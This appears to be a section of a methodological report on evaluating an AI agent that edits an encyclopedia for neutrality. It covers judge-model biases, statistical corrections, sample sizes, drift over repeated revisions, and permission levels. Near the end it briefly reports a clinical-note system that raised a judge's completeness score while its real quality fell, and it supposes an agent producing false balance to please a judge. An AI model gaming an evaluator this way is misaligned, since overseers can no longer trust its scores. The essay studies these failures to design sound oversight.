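An agent patrolling an encyclopedia would face the same problem as Bertsch and Bethard's puffery classifier, because most of the sentences it meets need no flag. The models of 2023 and 2024 that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested classified 63% of biased sentences and 53% of neutral ones correctly. If 10% of sentences are biased, 1,000 sentences give these results:

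| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 biased sentences | 63 | 37 |
| 900 neutral sentences | 423 | 477 |

Only 63 of the 486 flags (13%) are correct. An editor who picked sentences at random would find a non-neutral one 10% of the time, so the flags would save almost no work. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the agent could wrongly flag only 7% of neutral sentences, instead of 47%. Current models probably do better than those of 2023, but even if an agent correctly classified 90% of neutral sentences and 90% of non-neutral ones, half its flags would be wrong.

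The same error rates ruin any attempt to measure how biased an encyclopedia is. The models would flag 49% of the sentences when 10% are biased. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction from medical screening:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of neutral sentences that the judge passes. Here the formula gives (0.486 + 0.53 − 1) / (0.63 + 0.53 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.16 = 10%, which is the right answer. But the 53% specificity is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 55%. At 51% the formula gives −3%, and at 55% it gives 20%. Dividing by 0.16 magnifies every error about six times, so the correction is unreliable when the judge is barely better than guessing.

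### How many articles

The four judges in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* rated 70% of Wikipedia's articles neutral on average and 61% of Grokipedia's. To detect a gap of that size between an agent and human editors, the testers can estimate the number of articles they need from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.61 × 0.39) / 0.09² ≈ 430

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With 100 articles from each, the size of the Wiki Live Challenge, the testers could reliably detect only gaps of about 19 points or more.

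Having both write about the same subjects reduces the number needed if some subjects are harder for everyone. About 220 pairs are enough if the paired verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, but pairing doesn't reduce the number if the verdicts are uncorrelated.

The formula covers a single comparison. Testing puffery, certainty and slant each at the 5% level would give up to a 14% chance of at least one false positive if the scores were independent. Testing each at 1.7% instead lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the required sample size from 430 to about 580.

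### What judge models get wrong

Paying people to read thousands of articles is expensive, so most testers will use judge models for part of the scoring. The four judges in the Grokipedia audit differed widely in strictness, and other studies have found more specific faults in judge models.

**Order.** Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. A judge with no order bias would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a percentage point of that, while GPT-5.4 was 8 points off and the small Qwen 3 8B was 19 points off. Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal the bias, because Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time. Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge in the Wiki Live Challenge, so the order of the articles there probably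 mattered little. Testers can show each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie, or have the judge rate each article alone.

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict for any of the 21 judges. But in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test in several languages, when people called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer text 69% of the time. Both results can be true, because a weak preference has the most influence when nothing else separates two texts. Two competent articles on the same subject are likely to be close to a tie, so length could affect the verdict. Judges also differ in which length they prefer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama and Gemini models preferred padded answers, while Claude slightly preferred shorter ones.

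*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) compared answers with and without an added clause that sounded authoritative but contained no information. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, preferred the answer with the clause in every pair, though it marked down obvious filler. These authoritative but empty clauses are very nearly what Wikipedia's editors mean by puffery, so a judge with this preference would reward the fault it was supposed to count. Testers can check a judge for this preference with pairs of paragraphs that differ only by such a clause.

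*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favor their own writing. Eight recent models answered 620 medical questions, then each ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. The study compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with the average rank it got from the other seven. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. Both ranks refer to the same answer, so better writing can't explain the difference.

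Other studies disagree about how general this is. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), only 8 of 20 models favoured their own output over text of equal quality, while 9 marked it down. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections rather than generated prose. The preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selection it was, and labelling a selection as the judge's own was enough to raise its score. This suggests that in written answers, judges either recognise their own style or favour it because it matches their idea of good writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a stronger bias for texts that the judge identified as its own, which supports the first explanation.

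For an encyclopedia, it hardly matters why a model favours its own writing. A model that treats a needless "possibly" as neutral will write one and then approve it as a judge. The panel of judges should exclude the agent's own model and related models, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models tended to be wrong about the same items. Their effective number was

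k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2. A panel of four with the same correlation would be worth 1.8 judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Neutrality is a different task, but models that all learned from Wikipedia could easily share mistakes about it. Four verdicts on one article are therefore not four observations, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that counting them that way can change a study's conclusion.

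### Calibrating the judges against editors

The obvious safeguard is to compare the judges with experienced Wikipedia editors, on many more articles than the ten pairs behind the Wiki Live Challenge's validation. The calibration would work like this:

1. Draw articles at random from those in the test, half by people and half by the agent.
2. Remove signs of the author, such as formatting habits and leftover links.
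3. Have three editors rate each article independently, with the source packet in front of them.
4. Ask the editors afterwards to guess who wrote each article. If they usually guess right, the ratings weren't truly blind.
5. Report how often the editors agree with one another and with each judge, after allowing for chance.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference. In the study by Norman and colleagues, a judge that agreed with people 85% of the time scored only about 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A good record on one task also doesn't guarantee that a judge will do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on one benchmark and twentieth on another.

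Testers should measure the judge's error rates separately on human-written and agent-written text. Suppose that 70% of the articles from each source are neutral and that the judge passes 90% of those. Suppose it also passes 30% of the faulty human articles but 50% of the faulty agent articles, because the agent's are more fluent. The raw pass rates are then 72% for people and 78% for the agent. If the testers correct both with the error rates from human text, they get 70% and 80%, which widens the gap from 6 percentage points to 10 when there is no real difference.

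This happens with real judges. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one subject, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

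Editors' time is the scarce resource. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, 200 articles rated by editors, and a true neutral share of 70%. If the editors' ratings serve only to correct the judge, the margin of error is about 8 points, however many more articles the judge rates. Ignoring the judge and using the editors' 200 ratings directly gives about 6 points. A third method combines the two:

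estimate = editors' share on the sample + λ × (judge's share on all articles − judge's share on the sample)

The weight λ is smaller for a weaker judge. If editors call 66% of the sample neutral, and the judge calls 75% of the sample and 78% of all the articles neutral, the estimate with λ = 1 is 69%. With the best λ and plenty of judge ratings, the margin of error falls to about 5 points. The method works only if the editors' sample is random.

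*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an example of a judge that agreed closely with people overall but had a length bias that affected one version of a program more than the other. The judge's scores showed no difference between the versions, but the same kind of correction showed that one was better.

### Revising the same article twenty times

An agent that edits continuously will often revise its own earlier work. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models' revisions shifted student essays in much the same direction. If 20 revisions each shift a text by the same small amount, the total shift is 20 times that amount when they all go in the same direction, but typically only four or five times when the directions are random.

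Nobody seems to have measured neutrality over a long series of edits, but several experiments have measured other properties. The largest is *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), which tested 19 models on tasks that can be undone, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and then merging them again. A perfect editor would end up with the original document, so the researchers didn't need a reference answer. After 20 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost 25% of the content on average. Scores after two steps were a poor guide to scores after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two steps, but 48% and 64% respectively after 20.

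Those tasks reorganize a whole document, so they probably overstate the damage from ordinary copyediting. Developers have since released stronger models. Giving four of the tested models basic editing tools made the results slightly worse, although a tool that replaces only one sentence should protect the rest of an article. Testers should therefore give the agent the same interface it would use on the encyclopedia.

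*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) passed texts through 50 successive rewrites by models of that time. The positivity of the texts changed little when the models were asked to rephrase them without altering the meaning, and more when the models were asked to take inspiration from them or continue them. A request to "improve" an article gives a model an amount of freedom somewhere between these, so a test should vary the wording of the request.

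Perez and colleagues also fitted a line to the start and end of each chain, which would suit the suspicion that models pull claims toward a middle level of certainty:

final = a + s × initial

If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the chain of revisions moves every claim's certainty rating toward a / (1 − s). Suppose that ten revisions give a = 2.275 and s = 0.35 on the five-step certainty scale, so ratings converge on 3.5. After those ten revisions, a plain fact falls from 5 to about 4 and a tentative claim rises from 2 to about 3, while their average stays at 3.5 throughout. Each single revision would move either claim by no more than 0.15 of a step, which a reviewer would almost certainly miss.

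The agent would revise 50 articles 20 times each, in a new session every time. The requests would be ordinary, such as correcting the grammar or tidying a paragraph, and the agent could answer "no change needed". It would receive no new sources, so it would have no reason to change the certainty of any claim. Raters would score the original and versions 1, 5 and 20 in shuffled order.

Testers should check the claims one by one. Laban and colleagues found that general measures of similarity, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, captured at most a quarter of the variation in their detailed scores. The agent also shouldn't be able to see the score it will get. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a system revised 183 clinical notes over several rounds using feedback from a judge model. The judge's score for completeness rose in 176 of them, while the overlap with reference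 notes for the same consultations fell in 165. The system was adding every detail it could find, but the reference notes were selective. Similarly, an encyclopedia agent with a judge that rewarded balance could add an opposing view in every round until it had produced false balance.

### Matching permissions to results

An agent could have permission to flag sentences, propose deletions, rewrite or publish. Each can do a different kind of harm, so each needs different evidence:

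| Permission | Main risk | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a sentence | Wasted time | At least half the flags right on a realistic mix of sentences |
| Propose a deletion | One-sided removal of true material | Editors accept nearly all proposals, and matched subjects lose the same kinds of material |
| Rewrite, with review | Changes in certainty, unsourced additions | Certainty errors no more common than in editors' own rewrites, and almost no neutral sentences altered |
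| Publish without review | Undue weight, drift, rare serious errors | All four tasks, the 20 revisions and a randomized field test |

The models of 2023 would have failed a test of flagging, even though flagging looks like the safest permission to give an agent. Only 13% of their flags were correct, so an editor would have had to check about eight to find one real problem.

A deletion is easier to review than a rewrite because the reviewer can already see all the text involved. The reviewer still has to check the source before approving the removal of a word like "massacre", though not one like "iconic". A biased pattern across deletions is a greater danger. An agent could propose cutting minor scandals only from articles about one party, and each cut might look reasonable by itself. Only a comparison across the matched subjects would reveal the bias.

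Rewrites create work that deletions don't, because an editor has to check every needless change, such as those GPT-4 made. But GPT-4 was still better at repairing biased sentences than at finding them, so permissions don't need to be granted in a fixed order. An agent might reasonably be allowed to suggest rewrites of sentences that people have flagged, but not to flag sentences itself.

Letting an agent publish without review requires evidence about how often it makes rare, serious errors, and getting that evidence takes many test articles. If an agent writes 300 articles without one serious error, such as an unsourced accusation against a living person, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In an encyclopedia the size of Grokipedia, that would be 60,000 articles. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 articles without a serious error.

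Laban and colleagues call a model ready for unsupervised work in a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 steps. The best model they tested reached that in 11 of 52 fields. A similar rule for an encyclopedia could require that 98% of an article's claims keep their level of certainty and their sources after 20 revisions. An agent that passes should be allowed to edit unsupervised only on the subjects it was tested on, since an agent that writes well about beetles may not write well about elections. It should lose that permission whenever the developer changes the model or the operator changes the prompt, until it passes again.
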